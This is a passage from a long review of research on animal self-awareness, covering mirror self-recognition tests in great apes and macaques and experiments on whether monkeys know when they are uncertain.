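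An ape might do all this without thinking of its body as an obstacle. It could feel the lid push against its feet, had learned to open the box on the ground, and had probably watched others do so. The results show that gorillas are as good as chimpanzees at this task, but they don't show that either species solves it by reflecting on its own body.

Apes that recognised themselves were no better or worse at opening the box (r = 0.12, in 21 apes). This is poor evidence that the abilities are separate, because only two apes recognised themselves and almost every ape opened the box almost every time. The contrast between the species is also less clear than it looks, because 13 of the 15 chimpanzees, like the gorillas, opened the box but gave no clear sign of self-recognition. Both self-recognisers were chimpanzees, but this could be due to chance, since two apes picked at random from these 26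 would both be chimpanzees about one time in three. Most of the evidence for a real difference between the species comes from the earlier studies.

### Why gorillas might fail

One common explanation for gorillas' poor results in mirror tests is that they avoid eye contact, so they don't look at the face in the mirror and can't learn that it is theirs. In 1999 Daniel Shillito and colleagues gave two gorillas angled mirrors, which reduce eye contact with the reflection, for at least 15 hours. The gorillas took little interest and did not explore their bodies. In later tests with ordinary mirrors they sometimes touched their marks, but not notably more with the mirror than without it. The Arnhem gorillas held mirrors at eye level for about as long as the chimpanzees did, which suggests that they were not avoiding their reflections, although the researchers could not tell exactly where they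 were looking.

Aggression could also hinder self-recognition, since an ape that threatens its reflection as a rival has little chance to discover that it is looking at itself. Small mirrors, which never show the whole body, seem to prevent this aggression. *Small Mirrors Do the Trick* (Kopp, Ebel and colleagues, 2021) found that 9 of 47 chimpanzees displayed at or attacked a large mirror, but none attacked a small one. The Arnhem gorillas showed almost no social behaviour towards their small mirrors and still did not recognise themselves, so aggression cannot explain their failure, though it may have hindered some gorillas in earlier studies.

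The third explanation is rearing. Three of the gorillas that reportedly passed had grown up with extensive human contact, and Povinelli has suggested that this may reactivate a dormant ability. But the video evidence for these gorillas is not public, and animals that live closely with people also get more practice with mirrors and more chances to pick up unintended cues. To test the idea, researchers would have to compare human-reared and zoo-reared gorillas under the same conditions.

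The remaining explanation is that gorillas lack the capacity, which Povinelli and Gallup each attribute to its loss during gorilla evolution. The failures with angled mirrors, small mirrors and wrist marks all support this explanation. However, the capacity may be rare in gorillas rather than absent, as Povinelli has also proposed. This would fit the finding that most gorillas fail but an occasional one, such as Xebo, passes. Gorillas would then differ from chimpanzees only in degree.

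### How much chimpanzees differ

In a 1993 study of 105 captive chimpanzees, Povinelli and colleagues found no compelling evidence of self-recognition in about 65 per cent of the animals. Age seemed to matter a great deal. Chimpanzees under six rarely showed signs of self-recognition, while Vanhooland and colleagues put the share that did at about 80 per cent between the ages of 8 and 16, and 35 per cent in older animals.

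The age pattern, however, comes from self-directed behaviour. Heyes reanalysed the 38 chimpanzees in the study that also took a mark test and found no reliable relation between age and passing. She asked whether chimpanzees could plausibly acquire a self-concept as they grow up and then lose it as adults. A change in motivation seems more likely. The older chimpanzees looked at the mirror for as long as the younger ones, but they may have been less interested in inspecting themselves. The study also compared different animals at each age, so some of the decline could reflect how the older ones grew up.

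The choice of mirror matters too. Kopp and colleagues gave their 47 chimpanzees, at six German zoos, a large fixed mirror for two hours and then small hand mirrors for another two:

| Mirror with which the chimpanzee explored its own body | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 8 |
| Small only | 9 |
| Large only | 3 |
| Neither | 27 |

The researchers would have missed nine of the 20 chimpanzees that explored themselves if they had used only the large mirror. Every group had the large mirror first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The researchers think novelty is a more likely explanation, because interest fell from the first session to the second with each kind of mirror. They did not compare the mirrors with non-reflective objects, and they counted a chimpanzee as exploring itself even if it did so only once.

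Differences in the brain may explain some of the variation. In *A neuroanatomical predictor of mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees*, Hecht, Mahovetz and colleagues (2017) twice gave 60 adults a drink containing blue dye, which stained the inside of the mouth, and then a mirror for ten minutes. A chimpanzee passed if it made at least five mirror-guided responses to the mark, while one to four counted as ambiguous. According to the paper's text, 25 passed, 14 were ambiguous and 21 failed, but its table gives 27 passes.

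The researchers also scanned the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that links the front of the brain with regions further back that combine vision with the sense of movement. In chimpanzees that passed, one branch of the bundle reached further into the frontal lobe on the right side, as it does in humans. Together, a chimpanzee's sex and the number of times it moved while watching its reflection explained 31 per cent of the variation in mirror responses. Adding the asymmetry of the fibres raised this to 44 per cent.

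Hecht and colleagues propose that the connection helps a chimpanzee combine the movements it intends, feels and sees. This would fit Mitchell's account of self-recognition as kinaesthetic-visual matching. But the finding is a correlation in adults, and it doesn't show whether the connection produces self-recognition or both result from something else, such as rearing.

Genes may also contribute. In 2016, Mahovetz and colleagues examined how variants of AVPR1A, a gene for a receptor of the hormone vasopressin, relate to chimpanzees' behaviour in front of a mirror. But Hecht and colleagues judge that age, sex, rearing and genetic factors explain only a modest part of the differences in self-recognition.

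### Heyes's objection

Average increases in larger samples are much smaller than the twenty-five-fold increase that Gallup reported in 1970. In one experiment from the 1993 study, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. Swartz and Evans (1991) tested 11 chimpanzees, and only one touched its marks more when the mirror was there. Heyes cited these figures in defence of her suggestion that the chimpanzees were merely recovering from the anaesthetic, since a sudden recovery isn't needed to explain a small average rise.

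Heyes's argument also depends on how often each species normally touches its face. In a 1984 study, monkeys touched their faces 0.3 times in five minutes and chimpanzees 6.1 times. On her account, a chimpanzee would pass the test because it resumes touching its face as the drug wears off, while a monkey would rarely touch its face even then. The contrast between apes and monkeys would then have nothing to do with self-recognition. Suarez and Gallup later counted 4.2 touches in five minutes in another group of monkeys, but Heyes replied that the two studies used different species and conditions, and called for a single experiment comparing monkeys and chimpanzees.

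She also described an experiment that would test self-recognition directly. Researchers would mark each chimpanzee as Gallup did, then film it with and without a mirror and with nobody present. If chimpanzees use the mirror to find the marks, they should touch the marked places more than the unmarked ones, but only when the mirror is there. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues replied in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* (1997) that chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear much more than the unmarked ones, as described earlier. A habit of touching the face would not produce that preference.

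Heyes had similar doubts about self-directed behaviour, since a chimpanzee might groom itself at a mirror just as it would anywhere else. *Age differences in the ability of chimpanzees to distinguish mirror-images of self* (Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli, 1996) compared chimpanzees facing a mirror with chimpanzees facing a video of others. Heyes had already objected to this design because watching strangers might distract a chimpanzee from its usual grooming.

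The transparent plastic at Arnhem is a better control because it shows no strangers. The chimpanzees touched or groomed themselves 41 times near a mirror and once near the plastic, while the gorillas did so 23 times near a mirror and 16 times near the plastic. Ordinary grooming could account for much of the gorillas' behaviour but not for the chimpanzees'. Chimpanzees also do some things at mirrors that are hard to mistake for grooming. In Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome*, Povinelli describes a chimpanzee named Megan who backs up to the mirror to inspect her genitals, in a posture that he says chimpanzees never adopt without a mirror.

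Heyes was right that the early experiments lacked important controls. Her explanation may still account for some marginal passes, in which a chimpanzee touched its mark only once or twice more with the mirror than without it, but it does not account for the clear passes.

### What it means for a species to pass

When researchers say that chimpanzees pass the mirror test, they mean that some chimpanzees do. A few sound cases are enough to support that claim, but they don't show that a typical chimpanzee can recognise itself. The claim that gorillas fail is riskier, because one well-documented pass would prove that some gorillas can recognise themselves.

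The number of apes that pass also depends on the threshold researchers set. If Vanhooland and colleagues had counted a single instance, as Kopp and colleagues did, one of their gorillas might have passed. If they had required five, as Hecht and colleagues did for responses to a mark, Tushi's result would have been ambiguous and only Erika would have clearly passed among the 26 apes.

An ape may also learn what it looks like without noticeably inspecting itself in a mirror. In *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos*, Shorland and colleagues (2020) showed eight bonobos old videos of themselves and of strangers, before and after three months with a large mirror. The keepers saw no obvious self-inspection, yet the bonobos afterwards spent less time looking at the videos of themselves and about as long as before looking at the strangers. They may only have got used to the bonobo in the mirror,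 but they had evidently learned something about its appearance that a count of self-directed behaviour would have missed.

Comparing members of the same species can also be useful. Chimpanzees have similar eyes, hands and brains, so a test is more likely to be equally fair to all of them. If self-recognition shares a basis with another ability, chimpanzees with one should tend to have the other. Krachun, Lurz and colleagues (2019) report such a link between self-recognition and social understanding in *Mirror self-recognition and its relationship to social cognition in chimpanzees*. To look for a similar link with bodily self-awareness, researchers will need a box-opening test that some chimpanzees fail.

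## Macaques in front of mirrors, before and after training

Macaques fail mirror tests even more consistently than gorillas. They have the hands and eyesight the tests require, and they do well on tests of whether they know when they are unsure, so they seem to have metacognition without self-recognition. But in 2015 and 2017 a team in Shanghai reported that rhesus macaques passed the mark test after a few weeks of training. If training can remove the failure so quickly, the earlier failure may show only that macaques don't understand mirrors well.

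### Long exposure without recognition

In his 1970 study, Gallup tested chimpanzees and three species of macaque (rhesus, stump-tailed and crab-eating). The macaques had up to 21 days with a mirror, about twice as long as the chimpanzees. Gallup and colleagues report that the macaques kept treating the reflection as another monkey and never used it to inspect themselves or investigate the dye on their faces.

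Longer exposure to a mirror did not help macaques recognize themselves. In *Absence of self-recognition in a monkey (Macaca fascicularis)* (Gallup, 1977), one young crab-eating macaque spent 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months and still showed no convincing sign of self-recognition. Gallup later kept two macaques with a mirror for 15 years. According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections*, they learned to ignore the "other monkey", but when they saw a person's reflection, they immediately turned to face the person.

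A macaque can ignore its reflection without recognizing it as its own. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, describe two rhesus monkeys that had lived with a mirror for years. After researchers turned the mirror away from the cage for several days and then turned it back, the monkeys threatened their reflections as if seeing them for the first time. Rhesus monkeys readily investigate dye marks on parts of their bodies that they can see directly, so indifference to dye doesn't explain their failure to investigate marks they can see only in a mirror.

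Yet macaques can use a mirror as a tool. In 1928, the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh reported that monkeys who saw food in a mirror learned to turn away from the glass and go to the food itself. In later experiments, macaques used mirrors to find hidden food and to reach for an object hanging above their heads. On Mitchell's account, they must therefore lack kinaesthetic-visual matching.

### Wild baboons

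Nearly all of this evidence comes from small numbers of captive monkeys. *Wild recognition* describes a mark test on two troops of wild chacma baboons, close relatives of macaques, in Namibia. The researchers fixed mirrors near the baboons' water points and marked the animals with a laser pointer instead of dye, so they did not have to catch them. They moved the laser spot slowly to make it easier to notice.

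| Position of the laser spot | Tests | Tests in which the baboon touched the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot, in plain view | 123 | 79 |
| Cheek or ear, no mirror | 103 | 1 |
| Cheek or ear, baboon looking in the mirror | 135 | 1 |

The mirror tests covered 51 baboons, far more than most studies of this kind. The baboons cared about a spot they could see directly on themselves, but the mirror did not affect whether they touched one on their faces. They seemed to understand the mirror in other ways. Some startled when a higher-ranking baboon appeared in it, then looked over their shoulders to check.

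The result is weaker than it appears, because the baboons had spent a median of only 15 minutes at the mirror before a test, and none had spent more than 200 minutes. Gallup's chimpanzees took two or three days to begin inspecting themselves. The researchers also did not check whether a baboon could see the laser spot in the mirror from every angle. Wild chimpanzees showed no sign of self-recognition during three years with a large mirror, so failure in the wild may not mean that a species lacks the ability. The captive macaques had far more time with mirrors, so they provide better evidence of failure.

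### Monkeys with head implants

The first serious challenge to these negative results came from monkeys that had undergone surgery for other experiments. In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) studied five male rhesus monkeys that had lived with small mirrors for most of their lives and had blocks of blue acrylic screwed to their skulls for brain recordings. The team noticed two of them looking into a mirror, sometimes holding it at an angle, while grooming around the implant. The researchers gave these two the ordinary mark test, and both failed.

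The team then filmed all five monkeys with a small mirror, a large mirror, and the same mirrors covered in black plastic. With the small mirror, the monkeys touched the implant area or their genitals nearly ten times as often as with the covered one. When first shown the large mirror, some monkeys looked behind it or reacted to the reflection as if it were another animal, but this mostly stopped within the first hour-long session. The team concluded that the monkeys recognised themselves, and that the implant was a "super mark", important enough to the monkeys to make them look, unlike a spot of dye.

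Anderson and Gallup replied that the monkeys could surely feel a block screwed to their heads, which makes it a poor substitute for dye. They also objected that the study reported neither a baseline nor how often the monkeys handled the block while looking elsewhere.

The covered mirror was an imperfect baseline, so the objection still holds. The researchers counted these touches only when the monkey was facing the mirror, so they seem to have left out touches made while it looked elsewhere. The monkeys looked at the small mirror roughly three times as often as at its black cover. A monkey that scratched its implant at random moments would therefore also have scored higher with the mirror uncovered, though probably not ten times higher.

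The touches to the genitals are weaker evidence of self-recognition than they may seem. National Geographic's *monkey self recognition not so fast* points out that a monkey can see its genitals without a mirror and often handles them anyway. The implants are more informative because the monkeys could not see them directly. The day after surgery, two monkeys tried to pull the metal post off their heads while watching themselves in the mirror. They could presumably feel the post, but they may also have used the mirror to guide their hands.

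The failed mark tests are hard to interpret. One of the study's videos shows a monkey grooming around his implant at the mirror with the green test mark still on his cheek. Perhaps he knew the face was his and did not care about the dye, or perhaps he was using the mirror only to deal with something he could already feel. Making a mark more attractive does not seem to be enough, since marmosets marked with chocolate paste did not use a mirror to explore it. Anderson and Gallup proposed removing the implants, letting the wounds heal and repeating the mark test. A pass would be impressive, but a failure would not show whether the monkeys did not recognize themselves or did not care about the dye.

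### Pairing a felt spot with a seen one

In an experiment published in 2015, Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai trained rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror. They held each monkey's head still and shone a high-powered laser on its face. The laser irritated the skin, so the monkey felt the spot and saw it in the mirror at the same time. If the monkey touched the spot, it got food.

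The team then used a weaker laser that the monkey could see but not feel. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017), a commentary on the Shanghai experiments, reports that after 12 to 38 days of training the monkeys touched the spot in up to 95 per cent of trials. They kept touching it without the irritation or the food. They also touched their faces when the researchers added a mark to a video image that worked like a mirror.

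*Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* (Institute of Neuroscience, 2015) reports that the trained monkeys learned to pass the standard mark test and that five of the seven monkeys in the study showed self-directed behaviour. Some touched a mark on the face or ear and then looked at or smelled their fingers, as Gallup's chimpanzees had done. They also used mirrors, without prompting, to inspect parts of the body they could not normally see. Scientific American, however, reports that five of the seven passed the mark test.

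Gong said in Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?* that the effect of training lasted at least a year. Untrained monkeys failed the mark test and did not pick up the ability from trained ones.

Gallup thought the monkeys were doing what they had been trained to do over thousands of trials, and compared the experiment to teaching someone the answers to an IQ test. He had made the same complaint about a 1981 experiment in which Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies that they could see only in a mirror.

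But Gallup and colleagues had also explained in 2002 how to distinguish trained behavior from real self-recognition. They wrote that if the pigeons had learned what chimpanzees know, the birds should also have begun to preen themselves at the mirror, which they did not. The macaques seem to have met this standard. *Wild recognition* similarly argues that training cannot explain the things the monkeys did with mirrors that nobody had trained them to do.

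In the 2015 experiment, the monkeys had earned food for touching their own faces in front of a mirror, and this habit might have spread to other parts of the body. To rule out this explanation, the team had to train monkeys without rewarding them for touching themselves at all.

### Pairing a felt position with a seen one

Gong (2017) says in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Monkeys* that the team designed its next experiment to address the objection that the monkeys had learned only a conditioned response. The researchers again held each monkey's head still in front of a mirror, but now shone a harmless laser spot on a board beside the monkey. The monkey could see the spot only in the mirror and got food for touching it precisely. It had to match the position of its hand, which it could feel, to the place it saw in the mirror. The training never involved a mark on the monkey's face or body.

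After two to four weeks, the monkeys touched the spot of light in up to 100 per cent of trials, and they kept doing so without food rewards. The researchers then shone the spot on the monkeys' faces for the first time. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Monkeys Show Spontaneous Mirror Self-Recognition After Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017) reports that all three trained monkeys touched the right place. All three also passed the standard dye test, in the training chair and in their home cages.

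Success with the laser spot alone would not show much, because the monkeys had learned to reach for a spot wherever the mirror showed it, and their faces might have been just another place to reach. But the dye was a different kind of mark, and the monkeys were free to ignore it in the home cage. They also used the mirror there to explore parts of their bodies that they could not normally see, while untrained control monkeys did not.

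Liu and colleagues also put a trained and an untrained monkey in one cage, separated by either glass or a mirror. The monkeys behaved socially towards each other through the glass. With the mirror, only the trained monkeys touched themselves in response to what they saw, and they inspected their genitals and other body parts more than the untrained monkeys did. The trained monkeys evidently treated the reflection differently from a companion.

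This second experiment is the better evidence, though it had only three trained monkeys. It also answers much of the criticism in *Mirror self-recognition*, a review by Anderson and Gallup (2015) published between the two experiments. They objected to attempts to "engineer" passes by conditioning and stressed that monkeys had not convincingly explored their own bodies spontaneously. The 2017 monkeys had practised using a mirror but not inspecting themselves.

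### What did the training change?

In both experiments, the monkeys did more with the mirror than touch the kind of spot that had earned them food, which suggests that the training taught more than a response that looks like recognition. In the second experiment, they had never earned food for touching themselves. Other attempts also suggest that practice at touching marks is not enough. In 2007 Peter Roma and colleagues trained capuchin monkeys to touch marks they could see directly on their bodies, but the capuchins did not use a mirror to touch marks on their faces.

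A weaker version of this explanation remains possible. Weeks of training may have made the monkeys unusually attentive to mirrors and taught them that reaching while looking into one is rewarded. Neither experiment rules this out, because the controls were untrained. A better control group would spend the same weeks in the same chair, reaching for spots they could see directly, before getting a mirror in the home cage.

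Alternatively, macaques may normally lack a precise link between where they feel their bodies to be and where they see them in a mirror. If so, training that supplies this link should produce self-recognition even if it never involves the face or rewards the monkey for touching its body. The 2017 experiment supports the prediction about the face. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021) bears on the prediction about rewards. The researchers sat one female Japanese macaque in front of a full-length mirror for two weeks while they gently touched her and moved her limbs. They gave her some food to keep her calm, but never as a reward for touching herself. She later touched laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed parts that she could not see directly. One monkey is a small sample, but her success is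 hard to attribute to rewarded touching.

*A modified mark test for own-body recognition in pig-tailed macaques (Macaca nemestrina)*, an earlier study from 2010, seems to point the other way. It tested two monkeys with dye on the chest, where they could see it only in a mirror. Neither touched it. The researchers then trained both to reach for food using only the mirror, and repeated the test. One monkey scratched the mark once. If any practice at mirror-guided reaching gave the monkeys what they lacked, both should have done better.

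The Shanghai training may have worked because it required more precision. Food is a larger target than a laser spot, and a monkey can find it by groping. Annika Paukner, who also worked on the 2010 study, told Popular Science in *The test used to see if animals are self-aware might not actually* that the Shanghai team continued training for about two weeks after the monkeys had reached perfect scores. She thinks the extra training may have changed their understanding of mirrors rather than their sense of themselves. Researchers could test whether precision matters by training one group of macaques on small targets and another on large ones for the same number of weeks, then giving both the mark test.

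Some independent evidence suggests that macaques can learn such a link. In a 2001 experiment, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained Japanese macaques to retrieve food with a tool while watching their hands on a video screen. Certain cells in the parietal cortex normally fire when a monkey sees something approach its hand. After training, these cells also fired when the monkey saw this only on the screen. Anderson and Gallup reasonably reply that it is unclear how this relates to self-recognition that develops without training, but the finding suggests that a macaque's brain can come to treat an image of its hand as the hand itself.

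In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) suggest that bodily self-consciousness may exist in many more species than people thought, and that a mirror can reveal it once an animal has learned to link what it feels with what it sees. This is compatible with the missing-link explanation, since training could supply the link to an animal that was already aware of its body. That explanation predicts that untrained macaques will do well on fair tests of body awareness that need no mirror, and that mirror training will not improve their scores. If training instead creates a new representation of the self, their scores might rise. The Shanghai experiments did not settle this, because they measured self-awareness only with mirrors and video.

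The results pose a problem for Boyle's suggestion that monkeys lack the capacity for the thought "that's me", because practice at finding spots on a board seems unlikely to give them that capacity. Either the monkeys already had it and only needed to learn how mirrors work, or an animal can pass the mark test and groom itself at a mirror without having that capacity. Boyle could reply that the training gave the monkeys their first good reason to have the thought, but then their earlier failures were not evidence that they couldn't have it.

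The missing-link explanation currently fits the results best, though it rests on very few animals. If it is right, an untrained macaque's failure to recognize itself in a mirror is poor evidence that it lacks bodily self-awareness, because the macaque may be aware of its body without knowing that the mirror shows it.

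## Tests of whether monkeys know when they are unsure

Macaques do not recognise themselves in mirrors without training, but they often behave as if they know when they have forgotten something. This is a dissociation between two kinds of self-awareness only if a monkey's ability to tell that it is unsure counts as a kind of self-awareness.

### Declining a memory test

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton published an experiment on rhesus monkeys that other researchers came to regard as the gold standard for this kind of work, according to Crystal (2019). A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick out the same picture from a set to win food. Hampton lengthened the wait until the monkeys made plenty of mistakes but still did better than chance. On some trials, after the wait but before the test pictures appeared, the monkeys could choose to take the test and get a favourite food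 if they were right, or decline it and get a food they liked less for certain. On other trials they had to take the test.

The forced trials show how often a monkey is right when it cannot decline a test. Suppose each test shows four pictures, and a monkey remembers the correct one on half the trials and guesses on the rest. On forced trials it will score 62.5 per cent, which is the 50 per cent it remembers plus the quarter of the rest that it guesses correctly. On the tests it chooses to take, it will also score 62.5 per cent if it declines at random, but 100 per cent if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. A monkey with a rough sense of its own memory should score somewhere in between.

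Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they had to take. They declined tests more often after longer waits, and they declined the great majority when Hampton left out the first picture, so that they had nothing to remember. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which studies an Arctic fox and also reviews earlier work, reports that when the monkeys were free to decline, their accuracy stayed high even after long waits.

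Hampton's later paper, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, set out four criteria for demonstrating metacognition. The animal must do something that researchers can score for accuracy or efficiency, and its performance must vary. It must also show a second behavior, such as skipping a test, that could reflect monitoring or control of its own thinking. Finally, researchers must check that this second behavior correlates with performance, for example that the animal skips the tests it would have failed.

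An animal can meet all four criteria without introspecting. In Hampton's example, a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. You can say yes because you know your own training and what six-year-olds are like, and your friend could judge this as well as you. If the friend asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for you. Hampton calls the mechanism behind the first judgment public and the mechanism behind the second private. Most of the dispute about monkeys is over which kind they use.

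Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, gave six monkeys a harder memory test. Each monkey saw five pictures in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000, and then had to touch whichever of two of them had come earlier. It got two food pellets for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and on two-thirds of trials it could decline the test and get one pellet instead. The monkeys were most accurate when several other pictures had come between the two, and they declined most often when the two had been close together. They seem to have monitored how well they remembered the order of events, as well as whether they remembered a picture at all.

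### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Kornell, Son and Terrace had rhesus monkeys bet on their answers after giving them. The monkeys first learned to bet on tests of perception, then carried the skill over to a memory test. In the memory test, a monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the only one of the nine it had seen before. Before finding out whether it was right, it chose between an icon for a large bet and an icon for a small, safe one. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

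*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes a study by Morgan and colleagues (2014) that made the large bet riskier. The monkeys won or lost tokens that they could exchange for food. Choosing the high-risk icon brought a large gain after a right answer and a substantial loss after a wrong one, while choosing the low-risk icon always brought a small gain. The monkeys tended to bet high when they were right and low when they were wrong, whether they bet before or after the test. The early bets are particularly useful because a monkey that has not yet seen the test can't be judging how easily it answered.

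### Learned cues

A learned cue could explain the results of the first report of metacognition in an animal, published in 1995. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz, another for any lower tone, and a third to skip to an easy trial. It skipped most often when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. But it could have skipped these tones because it had learned that they rarely led to a reward, without noticing any doubt.

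Hampton's experiment provides good evidence against this explanation. His monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they could not have learned which pictures to avoid. Their use of the decline option also carried over immediately to trials with no picture and to waits of different lengths.

A monkey might instead learn from its own behaviour, since animals often hesitate when they don't know an answer and could learn to bet low after hesitating. Hampton points out that this could explain the bets in the 2007 experiment, where slow answers went with both errors and small bets. It explains his own results poorly, because his monkeys decided before they saw the test. He concedes that they might have noticed from their posture or general alertness that they were not paying attention. However, this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture made them alert.

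The experiment on memory for order is more open to this objection because the monkeys could see the two test pictures while they decided. They took an average of 1.57 seconds to decline a test and 1.37 seconds to accept one. Templer and colleagues reply that these times did not vary reliably with the number of pictures that had appeared between the two, whereas how often the monkeys declined did. This weakens the objection, but a study of only six monkeys could easily have missed a small difference in times.

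Researchers have also disagreed about the evidence as a whole. In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote (2009) used formal models to argue that low-level mechanisms could explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) replied in the same volume, in *Animal Metacognition*, that associative learning explained some of the important results poorly.

Other experiments favour Smith and colleagues. In some, the monkeys received all their rewards and penalties for a block of trials together, making it hard to learn which stimuli led to rewards. In another, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and it still used the decline option appropriately, although nothing on the screen showed that its memory was worse. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) also cites a finding that a second, simultaneous task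 harms monkeys' judgements of their own uncertainty more than it harms their answers, whereas a simple habit should not need so much attention. Learned cues probably contribute to some results, as they do in people, but they don't explain all of them.

### Response competition

An animal could also skip the right trials without using any cue. If it knows the answer, it goes straight to that answer. If it doesn't, no answer attracts it strongly, so it is more likely to press the skip button. This is called response competition, and it could explain the dolphin's behaviour because all three paddles were available at once.

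Offering the two choices at different times prevents a strong urge to answer from blocking the other response. Hampton's monkeys accepted or declined before the test, and Kornell's monkeys bet after it. Templer and colleagues used a partial version of this control. Their monkeys could see the test pictures, but touching them did nothing until the monkey had accepted the test.

### Disrupting confidence but not memory

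If monkeys judge their memories by a separate process, damage to that process should impair the judgements but not the memories. In January 2017 a team led by Yasushi Miyashita reported a result of this kind in Science. The team scanned macaques' brains while they judged their own memories. Hirshon (2017) explained on AAAS's programme Science Update that one area of the prefrontal cortex dealt with older memories and another with recent ones. Juntendo University's *You know what you know?* (2017) reports that the team also tested what happened when these regions stopped working. According to Subias and colleagues, temporarily shutting down specific frontal regions made the monkeys worse at judging their memories but no worse at the memory tests.

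Disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex has also impaired monkeys' confidence judgements without affecting the accuracy of their answers. In one such study, by Cai and colleagues, the monkeys relied on their reaction times only after the disruption. This is good evidence that they normally judge their performance by something other than how long they hesitate.

Betting requires a monkey to weigh rewards as well as assess its memory. A monkey that bets badly after disruption may have lost its sense of how well it remembers, or may just have become worse at gambling. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare bets on the monkey's own performance with bets on something else.

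### Gambling on oneself or on the environment

Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*. Four male rhesus macaques had to say whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Before each attempt, they chose between two clouds:

| | Gamble on own performance | Gamble on the environment |
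|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100 white dots | 10 to 90 blue dots |
| Dots moving in the same direction | 3 to 75 per cent | All |
| Chance of juice after a right answer | 100 per cent | 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the number of dots |

With the white dots, the monkey's only risk was misjudging the movement. With the blue dots, it was almost sure to judge correctly but might still get no juice. Both clouds moved downwards while the monkey chose, and the chosen one then turned left or right. The monkey could therefore see how difficult the task would be but could not work out the answer in advance.

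Over 48 sessions, the monkeys chose the white dots more often when the movement was clearer and when the blue dots offered worse odds. However, across all seven levels of difficulty, one of the four monkeys was not more likely on average to choose the white dots when its chance of success was higher. When the researchers looked only at the four easiest levels, all four monkeys showed the expected pattern. They ran this second analysis because the first result was weak, so it deserves less weight.

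The researchers also re-analysed data from 23 people who had done a similar task. The people gave about equal weight to their own chance of success and to the odds set by the environment, whereas the monkeys gave noticeably less weight to their own chance.

A monkey could do all this by learning that clear movement usually leads to juice. The researchers therefore compared trials on which the white dots were equally clear but the blue dots offered either good or poor odds. A monkey should turn down good odds only if it is especially confident about the white dots, but it has little reason to accept poor odds. The monkeys judged the movement more accurately after turning down good odds than after turning down poor ones (p = 0.013), so their choices reflected something besides the clarity of the dots.

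Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were assessing their own likely performance from trial to trial. Drifting attention is a simpler possible explanation. The same dots may look clearer to a monkey when it is alert, and it would then be more likely both to choose them and to judge them correctly, even without assessing itself. The researchers showed that a monkey's general willingness to choose the white dots in a session did not predict the improvement, but this doesn't rule out changes in attention from one trial to the next.

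In brain scans of three of the monkeys, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, area 45a, varied with the monkey's chance of judging the white dots correctly, while activity in another part, area 47/12o, varied with the odds attached to the blue dots. In 80 further sessions, the team tested three monkeys after aiming focused ultrasound at one of these areas, at a control region or, in sham sessions, at no target.

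Disrupting area 45a made the monkeys avoid gambling on their own performance, even when that was the better choice. Disrupting area 47/12o made them give less weight to the odds set by the environment. Neither disruption affected how accurately they judged the movement of the dots. This double dissociation between estimating one's own success and estimating outside odds was found in the same animals, so it avoids the problems of comparing species. It also makes a general loss of gambling skill an unlikely explanation for the effect of disrupting area 45a.

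The separation was less clear when both options were blue. Disrupting area 47/12o then made the monkeys choose worse than in the control sessions, as expected, but not significantly worse than disrupting area 45a did. People seem to rely on a single region for both estimates, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, whose connections resemble those of the two macaque areas combined.

### Risk without thoughts about oneself

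The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond to something inside them but denies that this has to be metacognition. He and David Williams have argued that a monkey may judge that an option is risky, or feel anxious about it, and choose the option that feels better. If it looks for more information, it may do so out of curiosity. It does not need to think about its own mind in any of these cases.

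The controls for learned cues and response competition don't rule out the possibility that monkeys are responding to anxiety rather than thinking about their memory. Anxiety is as private as a memory, and a monkey can feel it before a test. Ferrigno and colleagues found that macaques were more confident about high-contrast pictures, although contrast did not make them more accurate. This finding doesn't rule out anxiety either, because a monkey could feel safer with a high-contrast picture without thinking about its memory.

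The 2026 experiment counts against the simplest version of the objection. If monkeys had one general sense of risk, disrupting either brain area should affect their responses equally whether the risk came from their own mistakes or from the environment. Instead, disrupting each area affected responses to one kind of risk more than the other. Carruthers could reply that the brain has two ways of estimating whether an option will bring a reward, one of which uses information about how clearly the monkey sees. This seems right. The experiments show that monkeys use information about how well they are seeing or remembering, but the results don't require a monkey to think that it might itself be wrong.

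### Is a feeling of uncertainty self-awareness?

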